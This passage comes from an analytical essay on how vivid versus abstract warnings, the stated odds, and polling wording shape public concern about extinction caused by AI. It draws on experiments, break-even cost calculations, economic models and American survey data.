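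| Subject | Felt closeness, against reading a story | Felt closeness, against irrelevant writing | Policy attitudes, against reading a story | Policy attitudes, against irrelevant writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Satellite security | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.67 |

The system made both issues feel closer by almost the same amount, but it strongly changed opinions only on satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that people already had settled opinions about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellites. Participants who knew little about science funding shifted their attitudes by 0.32 compared with the group that read a story, while those who knew more hardly changed theirs. The experiments differed in other ways, including the questions used to measure attitudes, so this explanation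 is plausible but unproven.

Neither experiment was about AI risk. If the explanation is right, vivid stories of a takeover should most influence people who have never formed an opinion about it. This fits the Harvard audience, where people who already knew the subject changed their estimates less.

Detail also made the stories harder for some participants to believe. Some thought a 14-month wait was unrealistic, and one said the satellite story was "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Implausibility was the most common complaint in the satellite experiment, although the stories still changed opinions there. Readers would have to accept much more to believe a story about an AI takeover than one about a day without satellites.

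Vivid messages have been less successful with climate change. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) showed 1,654 American parents two versions of the year 2050, one in which society had acted on climate change and one in which it hadn't. Some parents read a factual report, while others read AI-written letters from a stranger living in 2050 or from their own child as an adult.

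The letters made parents feel more empathy for people in 2050 but barely changed their support for climate policy. On a seven-point scale, support was 0.01 points lower among parents who read the stranger's letters than in the report group, and 0.05 points lower among those who read their child's. Parents could also donate a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity. Donations were 3 or 4 percentage points higher in the letter groups, a difference that could have been chance. The analysis left out parents who had not opened both scenarios. More people remained in the report group (659) than in either letter group (515 and 480), so the parents who finished the letters may have been unusually patient or interested.

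Parents who read the letters also rated the good future as less likely than parents who read the report did, while their view of the bad future hardly changed. The difference for the good future was 0.42 points for the stranger's letters and 0.30 for the child's. Powdthavee and colleagues did not plan this analysis in advance and treat it cautiously. If the result holds up, a vivid warning could make people more pessimistic about a solution without making them want it more.

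*After the virtual flood* (Mol, Botzen and Blasch, 2022) comes closer to Weber's proposal, and its result was more encouraging. It tested whether experiencing a simulated flood in virtual reality would lead people to prepare for an unlikely disaster. In an investment game, people who had experienced the flood invested significantly more in protection than people who had not. Four weeks later their investments seemed to have fallen, but not significantly. Flooding is an easier case than a takeover, though, because people know that floods happen and what protection against them looks like.

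### Raising concern or correcting it

Campaigners who want people to be more concerned about AI could find these experiments somewhat encouraging. But the claim that vivid warnings correct neglect is stronger, because it requires people's concern to end up closer to what the odds justify.

Suppose that people who read an abstract warning would pay $5 a year in extra tax to prevent an AI catastrophe, whether the stated probability was 0.1% or 10%. After a vivid story, they would pay $200 in both cases. They would no longer ignore the danger, but their response still wouldn't depend on its probability. If $5 was far too little at 10%, $200 may be far too much at 0.1%. To correct this neglect of probability, the story would have to make them pay much more at 10% than at 0.1%.

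Researchers could also tell equally vivid stories about events that are practically impossible. Ashkinaze and colleagues show how to set up their system for a story in which gravity stops working. If people who wrote that story wanted the government to spend money on the problem, the system would be making events feel close however unlikely they are. Its designers acknowledge that someone could use it to make invented risks feel personal.

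The button-clicking experiment suggests how vividness might carry information about probability. The students paid attention to rare outcomes when they had seen them often enough. When the rare outcome was a win, 58% of those who had seen it at least as often as the odds implied chose the option that offered it, compared with 23% of those who had seen it less often. A single takeover film is like one click that produces the worst result, and it doesn't show how many other clicks would have been harmless.

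Researchers could have people explore 100 short, equally detailed futures, with a takeover in one of them to represent a 1% chance or in ten to represent 10%. They could compare these people with others who only read the percentages. If concern differed more between 1% and 10% among those who explored the futures, vividness would have made people more sensitive to the odds.

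## The case that a flat response to stated odds can be reasonable

A person who gives the same answer at 0.1% and at 10% may have thought it through. The policy might be worth having at either probability, the person might not believe the figures, or the possible loss might be so great that even small odds justify a very large effort. These defences don't cover every flat response, though, and some still look like plain mistakes.

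### Why a yes-or-no answer may not move

Suppose a law would cost the United States $100 billion and cut the chance of AI killing everyone by a tenth, so that a 1% chance became 0.9%. About 340 million people live in the country. American agencies use a "value of a statistical life" to decide how much to spend on preventing deaths. At $13 million a life, the whole population is worth about $4.4 quadrillion. The law breaks even at the probability p for which

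p × 1/10 × $4.4 quadrillion = $100 billion

This gives a p of about 0.023%, or 1 in 4,400. The law costs about $294 per person, and its value per person depends on the probability:

| Chance of extinction | Value of cutting it by a tenth, per person | Value for the whole country | Worth $100 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $130 | $44 billion | No |
| 0.1% | $1,300 | $442 billion | Yes |
| 1% | $13,000 | $4.4 trillion | Yes |
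| 10% | $130,000 | $44 trillion | Yes |

Someone can reasonably support this law at 1% and at 10%, because both figures are far above the break-even point. But the law is worth ten times as much at 10% as at 1%, so the most that person would pay for it should also rise steeply.

The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now values a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. Using this figure instead of $13 million lowers the break-even probability to about 0.021%.

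It is more doubtful whether the method suits extinction at all. Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that agencies start from what people will pay to reduce their own risk of dying by a small amount, often 1 in 10,000. If the average person would pay $1,300 for that, a statistical life is worth $13 million. The 0.1% row describes a reduction of that size, but the 10% row describes one a hundred times larger. At the same rate, each person would have to pay $130,000, which is more than a year's economic output per person (about $85,000). People can't pay in proportion to the risk once the sums approach everything they have, so it is reasonable to expect a tenfold rise in payment at low odds but not at high ones.

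The break-even probability also depends on other choices. Agencies value future benefits less than present ones. Shulman and Thornley's most cautious calculation discounts them by 7% a year, which would halve the value of averting a catastrophe ten years from now and raise the break-even probability to about 0.045%. Including people who live abroad or are not yet born, whom the calculation leaves out, would lower the break-even probability. Martin and Pindyck (2019), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, instead converted mass deaths into an equivalent fall in consumption. They also arrived at a large sum, finding that avoiding major pandemics would be worth 10% or more of annual consumption.

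The assumption that matters most is that $100 billion would cut the risk by a tenth, and nobody knows whether it would. The economist Charles Jones is far less optimistic in the baseline case of *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), where he assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove a quarter of the risk. For the United States that is about $29 trillion. If each life is valued at $13 million, spending that much would be worthwhile only if the chance of extinction were above about 2.6%. A person asked about a programme on that scale ought therefore to say no at 1% and yes at 10%.

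The threshold defence works for cheap safety tests but fails for a measure such as a long halt to AI development if the cost runs to trillions of dollars. It also works better for one person than for a population, because people disagree about what a law would cost and how well it would work, and so have different thresholds. As the stated probability rises from 0.1% to 10%, it should pass some of those thresholds, and the share of supporters should grow. If that share doesn't grow at all in a large sample, either almost everyone's threshold lies outside that range or people are not using the stated probability.

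### Why a reader might ignore the figure

A respondent may also give the same answer to different stated odds because they learn very little from the figures. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology) that governments should not act on such numbers. They consider the ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic and find that none works for AI existential risk.

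One way to arrive at a probability is to count past cases. An insurer can estimate a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, who form a reference class. Human extinction caused by AI has no such class. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that neither helps us judge whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

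Another way to estimate a probability is to reason from a theory. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand how size relates to frequency. AI risk depends on technical progress and on how governments and companies behave, and no settled theory predicts these.

That leaves the forecaster's judgment, which people might trust if the forecaster had a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a record can't show whether someone exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they are asked about. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. Under a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better. A forecaster who habitually reports tiny risks as 1% could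 therefore have an excellent reputation.

Later evidence supports part of this. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 forecasters and subject experts about dangers to humanity, along with shorter-term questions that researchers could check. After 38 of the shorter-term questions had resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found almost no correlation between accuracy on them and estimates of long-term risk, including extinction.

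The same results weaken another of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims. They wrote that if anyone's estimates deserve weight, it should be those of "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records on other questions), whose median estimate for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.38%, against 3% for AI experts. But the superforecasters did worse than the AI experts at predicting AI progress. They gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did, while the experts gave 8.6%. This doesn't show that the superforecasters also underestimated the danger, but it gives little reason to prefer their lower figure.

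A reader who distrusts a source can reasonably give little weight to the odds it states. Suppose she already puts the chance of extinction at 2% and gives a newspaper's figure one-tenth of the weight when she revises her estimate. If the newspaper reports 10%, she moves to 2.8%. If it reports 0.1%, she moves to about 1.8%. The reported figures differ by a factor of 100, but her estimates differ by a factor of only about 1.5, so her concern should hardly change. People's own estimates are also unstable, which would make even that small difference harder to detect in a survey.

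The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that people who avoid numbers still make estimates. In *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus points out that the two call for policies that help "even if the risk is negligible", and "negligible" is vaguer than any percentage. Their claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction is also a forecast. Aryeh Englander argued similarly, in a reader's comment on AI Snake Oil, the newsletter's former name, that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would make it worse, and that a sensible policy should also hold up if the risk is high.

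Narayanan and Kapoor answer part of this by placing the burden of proof on those who want to restrict people's freedom. Many people will accept this principle about government. It gives a citizen a reason to oppose a ban on powerful open models (which anyone can download and run) until somebody justifies the probability used to support the ban, but it doesn't show that the probability is low.

The threshold calculation also makes precision less important because, as Shulman and Thornley note, their case often needs only that the risk exceed some low value. A reader who can't tell 1% from 10%, but is confident that the chance is above 0.023%, still has enough reason to support the $100 billion law. A reader who distrusts the stated odds can therefore reasonably ignore the difference between two headlines, though distrust is a weak reason to treat the danger as zero.

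Researchers can test whether distrust explains the flat response by asking people afterwards what probability they believe. If groups told different odds give the same answers, they didn't accept what they were told, and their similar levels of concern follow from that. If their answers differ widely but their concern doesn't, distrust can't explain the flat response.

### When the loss is enormous

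The remaining defence is that extinction would be so bad that even a small chance of it deserves an extreme response, which leaves little room to respond more strongly to higher odds. Economists have tried to work out how large the response should be.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, imagine a benevolent planner who decides for humanity. If AI takes over and shares human goals, the economy grows by as much as 30% a year. If its goals differ, everyone dies. They ask what share of consumption the planner would give up every year, forever, to be certain of the good outcome. In their central case for this question, the planner would give up 87.5% to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction.

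That figure comes from a formula that one can apply to other probabilities:

share given up = 1 − e^(−p × (ln C + g/r))

Here p is the chance of immediate extinction, C is today's consumption as a multiple of the bare minimum for survival, g is the growth rate (30%) and r is the rate at which the planner discounts the future (3%). Growiec and Prettner's results imply a C of about 47,000. If the minimum were about $1,000 a year, C for an American would be closer to 50, so the table includes both values.

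| Chance of immediate extinction | Share given up, C = 47,000 | Share given up, C = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 1.4% |
| 1% | 19% | 13% |
| 10% | 87.5% | 75% |
| 50% | over 99.9% | 99.9% |

At low odds, the share the planner gives up rises steeply, about ninefold between 0.1% and 1% and four- to sixfold between 1% and 10%. It levels off only after that, because it can't exceed 100%. High stakes can therefore justify responding the same way to 50% and 90%, but not to 0.1% and 10%.

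These percentages are also a poor guide to what a taxpayer should offer today. The planner's income grows by 30% a year, so after giving up 87.5% of it the planner is back to today's consumption in about seven years. A respondent with a mortgage and an ordinary salary faces a much harder sacrifice.

Growiec and Prettner also calculate the largest chance of immediate extinction that the planner would accept in return for 30% growth instead of 1.75%. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, because a faster decline makes growth worth less to the planner but doesn't reduce the loss from death. Under the slower decline used in the table, the planner would accept a 45% chance of extinction. Under a somewhat faster decline, which Growiec and Prettner consider more realistic, the figure is only 0.28%, and under a still faster one it is about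 0.001%.

The acceptable risk also depends on the multiple C. If today's consumption is 50 times the minimum instead of 47,000 times, the acceptable risk in the 0.28% case rises to about 9%. The public can't judge how worried to be from a number that can move that far when one input changes. Growiec and Prettner call applying this kind of utility function to extinction "uncharted territory" and ask readers to treat the results with caution.

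Jones finds a similar pattern from different assumptions, counting only people now alive. In his model, the best amount to spend is nothing if the risk is 0.1%, 8.3% of GDP a year for a decade if it is 0.5%, 15.8% if it is 1% and 23.2% if it is 2%. These amounts look too high by his own figures. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person and, in the model, reduce the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at his value of $10 million per life. That doubt does not undermine the general pattern, in which the right amount is zero at very low odds and then rises as the odds increase.

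A high probability of catastrophe may even weaken the case for spending. Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that extinction risk makes people more impatient, because they are less sure anyone will be around to enjoy the benefits of an investment. At a 2% risk each year, for example, humanity has only a 55% chance of lasting 30 years. If people see most of that risk as unavoidable, they have less reason to pay for a safety programme whose benefits arrive decades later. This could flatten the response of someone who believes the odds completely, though the argument applies only to risk that the programme can't remove.

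The stakes argument supports a completely flat response only if extinction is treated as infinitely bad. A 0.1% chance and a 10% chance of it are then both infinitely bad in expectation, but so is a chance of one in a trillion, which makes the argument implausible. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that any chance of eternal damnation is reason enough to believe in God. Shulman and Thornley, who want governments to spend much more on preventing catastrophes, also reject policies that impose extreme costs on people alive today for tiny reductions in risk, since voters would not accept them.

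### Flat responses that would still be mistakes

These defences apply equally to plain and frightening warnings. If a law is worth passing at a 1% chance of catastrophe, it is worth passing whether or not the warning includes a robot. If readers respond to the odds in an abstract message but not in a vivid one, we need another explanation, such as the picture making the source less believable or the danger seem more likely.

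Offering the same amount at very different odds is the clearest mistake. If someone accepts that a catastrophe has a 0.1% chance in one case and a 10% chance in another, and that a policy would cut both chances by the same proportion, offering $50 for the policy in both cases makes no sense unless $50 is all they can afford. The nearly flat offers in the electric shock experiment are hard to excuse, because the amounts were small and participants had no obvious reason to doubt the stated chances.

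A yes-or-no question can also expose an error if one of the stated odds is below the break-even point. Someone who accepts the costs and benefits in the $100 billion example should oppose the law at 0.01%, but researchers who compare only 1% with 10% would not find out if that person supported it.

Equal worry at different odds is harder to judge, because no amount of worry is correct for a given probability. A parent may be as afraid at a 2% chance of losing a child as at 4%, and few people would call that irrational. But worry directs attention, and a person who is equally worried at 0.1% and 10% may spend as much time following the news, losing sleep and writing to politicians at either probability. Equal worry becomes a mistake when it determines how the person spends limited time. It is also more suspect if the same person's worry about floods or cancer rises with the odds.

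**Equal priority** is a mistake because priority depends on how AI compares with other dangers. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose estimates Shulman and Thornley use, puts the existential risk over the next century (which includes extinction and permanent collapse) at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 0.1% for nuclear war. A person who accepts those figures, and thinks a given sum would cut each risk by the same proportion, should put AI first. If better evidence then lowered their estimate for AI to 0.1%, they should rank it below pandemics and level with nuclear war. Keeping AI at the top would take money and attention from engineered pandemics, which they would now consider 30 times more likely to cause an existential catastrophe.

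## How worried the public is about extinction from AI

About three in four Americans say they are concerned when pollsters ask whether AI could threaten human survival. But few voters rank AI among their most important issues, and people asked to name likely causes of extinction without a list of options rarely mention it. The public can therefore seem very worried or indifferent, depending on the question.

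### Answers to direct questions

The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came out on 30 September, after a round of warnings about rogue AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own). The London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico on 13–15 September, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports the magazine's own poll of 3,008 registered voters, conducted from 29 May to 3 June. YouGov's *AI* (2026) reports a survey of 1,099 adults conducted from 31 March to 2 April.

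The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Yahoo and YouGov also ran a poll that year, and the technology site Android Central reported the results.

| Poll | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Concern that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |
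| Politico, September 2026 | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| YouGov, March–April 2026 | Concern that AI "will cause the end of the human race" | 18% very concerned, 27% somewhat |
| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | Whether advanced AI will do significant harm to humanity without proper safeguards | Half say very likely |
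| Yahoo and YouGov, 2025 | Whether AI will destroy humanity | 53% very or somewhat likely |

The Future of Life Institute's question differs most from the others because it covers any significant harm, not only extinction, and assumes that developers neglect safety. Someone who expects developers to take proper precautions could answer "very likely" and still think the actual danger is small.

Quinnipiac's 73% and YouGov's 45% come from similar questions with different wording. Quinnipiac asked about systems that "could potentially threaten" survival, and someone who puts the chance at 1 in 1,000 could truthfully say they are concerned about that. YouGov's "will cause" sounds more like a prediction. YouGov also offered "not sure" as an answer, which 18% chose, while about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion. Without the undecided respondents, the figures are 74% and 54%, and the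 gap narrows from 28 points to 20.

News between April and September probably explains some of the remaining gap, but wording seems to matter too. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, from September 2026, reports that 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned. Even the share among liberals was 12 points below Quinnipiac's figure for the whole country.

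Questions about belief also give very different results. In 2025, 53% of Americans told Yahoo and YouGov that AI was likely to destroy humanity, but in 2026 only 27% of voters told The Argument that extinction was likely. In the Yahoo poll, 63% also thought it likely that AI would escape human control, and 60% that it would help solve problems like curing cancer and stopping climate change. Since 53% and 60% add up to more than 100%, at least 13% of respondents must have thought it likely both that AI would destroy humanity and that it would help solve such problems. They may have meant that the cures would come first, but the same result could come from acquiescence, the tendency of some people to agree with whatever statement a pollster puts to them.

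### Two meanings of "concerned"

Two people can agree on how likely AI is to end the human race, and perhaps on how bad that would be, yet give different answers when YouGov asks how concerned they are about it, because they understand the question differently. If both put the chance at one in a million, one might answer "not at all" because extinction is so unlikely, while the other answers "very" because it would be terrible.

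Probability neglect is hard to identify in polls because an answer that seems to show fear regardless of the odds may only describe how bad the outcome would be. A pollster could separate the two meanings by asking how likely people think the event is, how bad it would be, and how much they worry about it.

Some of the concern may also have little to do with AI in particular. In February and March, YouGov asked 2,177 adults how concerned they were that "a technology" would end the human race (*Technology and Its Effects*, 2026). In total, 41% were concerned (14% very and 26% somewhat, with the difference due to rounding). A month later, 45% were concerned on the question that named AI. The four-point gap could be due to chance, given the two margins of error (2.8 and 3.8 points).

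If the word "AI" frightened people by reminding them of Skynet, we might expect it to add more than four points. But the comparison is loose because the figures come from two separate surveys. The survey about "a technology" also asked earlier whether a technology would become more intelligent than people, so many respondents may already have had AI in mind.

### Nearer dangers worry people more

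In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% of respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) found that most Americans worry about AI models harming people on their own, but want to slow AI development rather than stop it.

In YouGov's April survey, people were much less concerned about extinction than about other effects of AI. Each person rated a random ten of fifteen other possible effects, and the results for some of them are below.

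| Possible result of AI | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading video and audio deepfakes | 63% | 18% |
| Less human oversight of decisions | 57% | 23% |
| Manipulation of human behaviour | 53% | 27% |
| Replacement of human jobs | 45% | 31% |
| Creation of harmful weapons | 44% | 28% |
| End of the human race | 18% | 27% |

The figure for human oversight is the most interesting one for the study of takeover imagery, because takeover stories begin with humans losing control to machines. More than half of respondents were very concerned that humans would have less say in decisions, about three times as many as were very concerned about extinction. People can already see that loss of control in software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan.

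A poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC is consistent with this. About eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), published on 8 October. Nearly as many said the same about protecting workers.

The story also quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, whose main worry is losing his job to self-driving trucks. He brings up the *Terminator* films too, in which "the robots came back and killed everybody", and says people relate to that. He is only one man, but his vivid memory of the films hasn't displaced his more pressing fear about his income.

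A smaller survey in October 2025 gave a similar ranking. Clearer Thinking, a website about psychology and decision-making, had about 400 Americans rate 16 worries about AI. They rated misinformation, scams and authoritarian control well above the others, which were close together. A statistical model that included respondents' characteristics accounted for only 8% of the variation in concern.

### What comes to mind without a prompt

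The surveys so far measured people's reactions to an AI danger presented to them. AI scores much lower on salience, which is how readily a risk comes to mind without prompting.

In 2024, researchers asked people in Britain to name the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, without giving them a list to choose from. About 9% mentioned AI, close to the 10% who mentioned natural disasters. Climate change came first with 58%, followed by nuclear weapons (42%) and pandemics (37%).

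More people name AI when they can choose from a list. For YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,128 American adults chose up to three likely causes of extinction from a list in August 2025. Sixteen percent chose "Robots / artificial intelligence", fewer than chose nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%), pandemics (26%) or asteroids (22%). In a 2023 survey that allowed only one choice, about 4% of Americans picked AI. These results come from different countries and years, so the form of the question may not explain all the differences between them. Still, AI ranked well below the top cause in every survey.

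The YouGov list includes other disasters that people know mainly from films. Only 3% chose a zombie apocalypse and 2% an alien invasion, although films about both are as familiar and frightening as *Terminator*. People evidently don't judge a cause of extinction likely just because they can picture it, so most of those who chose robots or AI probably had another reason, such as news about AI or the arguments of people who work on it.

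Forced-choice questions also have a drawback, because choosing one answer leaves fewer choices for others. Republicans chose robots or AI slightly more often than Democrats (18% against 12%), but 56% of Democrats used one of their three choices on climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans. Democrats may have been just as concerned about AI but had fewer choices left to show it.

The Argument measured salience by asking voters for their two most important issues, and only 6% named AI. In all, 27% of voters thought extinction because of AI was likely, and the magazine reported that 25% of all voters thought so but did not rank AI as an important issue. That means only about 2% both expected extinction and put AI in their top two, while roughly 4% put AI there without expecting extinction. So most of the few voters who treat AI as a leading issue seem to do so for other reasons, such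 as jobs.

Voters who leave AI out of their two choices may still care about it, so the magazine's headline that they "don't care" may be too strong. They may use both choices on more immediate concerns, such as rent or a sick parent's medical care. They may also think extinction is decades away or that nothing they do will prevent it. Theusch, the truck driver, said there was nothing he could do to control AI. And some people who tell a pollster that extinction is "likely" may not believe it in a way that would lead them to act.

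Lakshya Jain, who runs The Argument's polling, thinks the danger remains theoretical to voters until they see effects in their own lives. He compares it with abortion. Polls showed that ending the US constitutional right to abortion would be unpopular, but they didn't show how badly Republicans would suffer for it until the Supreme Court ended that right in 2022. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis would give AI the same urgency.

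A 2023 American survey does not establish the same gap between belief and worry. In it, 22% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years, and 72% worried little or not at all about AI in daily life. These groups add up to 94%, so they need not overlap, and all of the 22% could have been among the 28% who worried more. The Argument's result is stronger evidence because it compares the same people's answers to both questions.

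### How the three views fit

If Sunstein's account of probability neglect applies to takeover imagery, we would expect many people to worry about AI even though they think a catastrophe is unlikely. The polls are compatible with that, since 73% told Quinnipiac they were concerned and only 27% told The Argument that extinction was likely. But worrying about an unlikely disaster can be reasonable, just as people reasonably insure their houses against fires they don't expect.

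People worry more about deepfakes than extinction and more about human misuse of AI than autonomous agents, and they think pandemics are more likely than AI to end humanity. These findings conflict with the same account, which also predicts that robot takeover will worry people more than less dramatic dangers. Supporters of the account could reply that vivid images matter only while people have them in mind, and that polling questions rarely bring them up. They may be right, but then the problem would be limited to the minutes after a film or a frightening news story.

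The second view, that people ignore abstract warnings, fits the low salience of AI but is less consistent with the answers to direct questions. Quinnipiac's question was plain and general, with no robots or victims, and nearly three-quarters of people still said they were concerned. So if abstract warnings fail, it is probably because they don't hold people's attention. Campaigners who want voters to care about AI on polling day may not succeed by describing the danger in more frightening terms.

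Support for regulation is also high without vivid campaigning. Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans wanted companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed AI development, and 9% were opposed. Since 73% were concerned about human survival, at least 13% supported the standards without having that concern. In YouGov's April survey, 75% wanted more regulation of AI and 45% were concerned about extinction, so at least 30% wanted more regulation but were either unconcerned about extinction or unsure.

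The third view is that a flat response to the stated odds can be reasonable. It fits people who want safety standards for reasons other than extinction, since they needn't change their minds when experts revise the odds. Distrust of the industry could have the same effect. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and people who distrust those leaders may want outside checks whatever probability of disaster they announce.

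If the third view is right, people should also be more divided over measures with large downsides, because these are worth having only if the odds of catastrophe are fairly high. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of AI development, 30% chose to stop work on powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety and 47% chose to slow down. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted a pause and 31% wanted development to continue. Support for a halt is far lower than support for safety standards, as we would expect if people weigh the downsides. But people could give the same answers without thinking about probability if they dislike bans on principle or simply prefer a middle option.

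### Why these polls can't show a response to the odds

If a poll finds that 73% of people are concerned about extinction from AI, that doesn't show whether their concern depends on the estimated probability. In one country, everyone might believe the latest expert estimate, say 10%, and 73% might worry about any chance above 1%. In another, 73% might be afraid of robots and ignore estimates. The poll result would be the same in both countries, but if the experts lowered their estimate to 0.1%, concern would disappear in the first and stay at 73% in the second.

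Pollsters could get closer to an answer by comparing each person's concern with their probability estimate, but words are a poor measure of probability. In the Politico poll, one respondent might use "moderate" for a 1% chance and another for 30%. Someone whose estimate fell from 20% to 2% might choose "moderate" both times, which would hide a tenfold change.

The options also seem to mix chance with severity. "Almost certain" can only describe how likely something is, but many people would call even a 0.1% risk "significant" if it threatened the whole human race. A respondent who chose "significant" may therefore have been expressing how bad extinction would be, as with "very concerned" in the YouGov question. Asking for percentages would avoid this confusion, although people's percentage estimates have their own weaknesses.

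Even perfect measurements of belief would not show whether people's estimates of the danger shape the policies they support. In the Politico poll, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, against 60% of Donald Trump's voters. Harris voters were also more likely to want a pause (58% against 44%). These differences would fit with people responding to probability, but party could also explain both. Trump has dismissed warnings about existential risk, and voters who trust him may follow him on the danger and on the policy without connecting the two.

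Other polls show the same political divide. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on interviews on 18–21 September, found that 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. Robot films are unlikely to explain the gap, because Democrats and Republicans have seen much the same ones. When YouGov polled 20,810 adults in 2023, 46% were concerned about extinction, and liberals and conservatives were about equally concerned.

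A frightening film can also raise people's estimates of the probability of extinction from AI. A poll could therefore show those estimates and support for a pause rising together, even if hearing an expert's estimate would not have changed anyone's mind.

Giving different odds to randomly chosen groups would avoid these problems, because the groups would then be about the same in party, fear and trust. None of these pollsters gave respondents any odds.

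## How far people's probability figures can be trusted

Pollsters could ask for percentages instead of vague answers such as "moderate", but people's percentages also depend on the question. One group of college graduates put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 2% in one survey and at 1 in 30 million in the next. People this unsure about figures might worry equally about a stated 0.1% chance and a stated 10% chance because neither number means much to them, even if they have seen nothing frightening.

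### Two percent or 1 in 30 million

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates alongside its 2022 tournament for superforecasters and experts. Its research director, Ezra Karger, discussed the results in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The graduates' median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures fell between the superforecasters' medians (1% and 0.38%) and the experts' (6% and 3%).

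The public's probability estimates may be less reliable than those of forecasting tournament participants. When the Forecasting Research Institute later checked short-term forecasts, its sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median tournament participant, which is about the distance from the middle of the field to the bottom 3%.

The institute also went back to the same graduates with a different question. It gave them about ten examples of known probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin toss, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning over a lifetime, and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming US president. It then asked them to fill in the X in a "1 in X" chance of each disaster.

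| Outcome by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", after examples | First estimate divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

A gap this wide could reverse a policy judgment. The imaginary $100 billion law is worth its cost if the chance of extinction is above about 1 in 4,400. An estimate of 2% is 88 times that threshold, while 1 in 30 million is about 1/6,800 of it. The typical graduate would have good reason to support the law after the first survey and to oppose it after the second.

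The graduates were more consistent about how AI compares with other dangers. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes in the first survey and 50% in the second. The ratio of two medians is only a rough measure of AI's share of the total risk, but the graduates may have had a fairly stable idea of that share while having very little idea of how large the total was.

### The format and the examples

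The institute changed both the answer format and the examples that came before it. Separating their effects would require four groups, one for each combination of format (percentage or "1 in X") and examples (shown or not shown). The graduates were also answering for the second time, and some may have taken the new question as a hint that their first answers were too high.

The closest evidence on the separate effects of the institute's two changes comes from three experiments on other low-probability hazards. Persoskie and Downs (2015) report in *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood* that people gave very different estimates when they answered as "1 in x" and as "x in 100,000". Showing them the probabilities of other risks did not shrink that difference, but it did reduce gross overestimates of rare events. Estimates of more likely events changed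 less. Both of the institute's changes therefore probably mattered, although the experiments did not test percentages or a danger with no track record.

People also react differently to the same probability in different formats. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), a 5% chance generally seems less risky than "1 in 20", which seems less risky than "5 in 100". This may help explain the graduates' answers. If 1 in 1,000 sounds more alarming than 0.1%, someone who wants to say "extremely unlikely" will need a larger X.

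People's estimates can shift towards the examples they are shown. In follow-up work, the institute removed the lowest probabilities from its list of examples, and several people chose the lowest one left. Karger isn't sure how to interpret this. These people may have had no idea of the right number, or they may have meant that the risk was as small as the list allowed.

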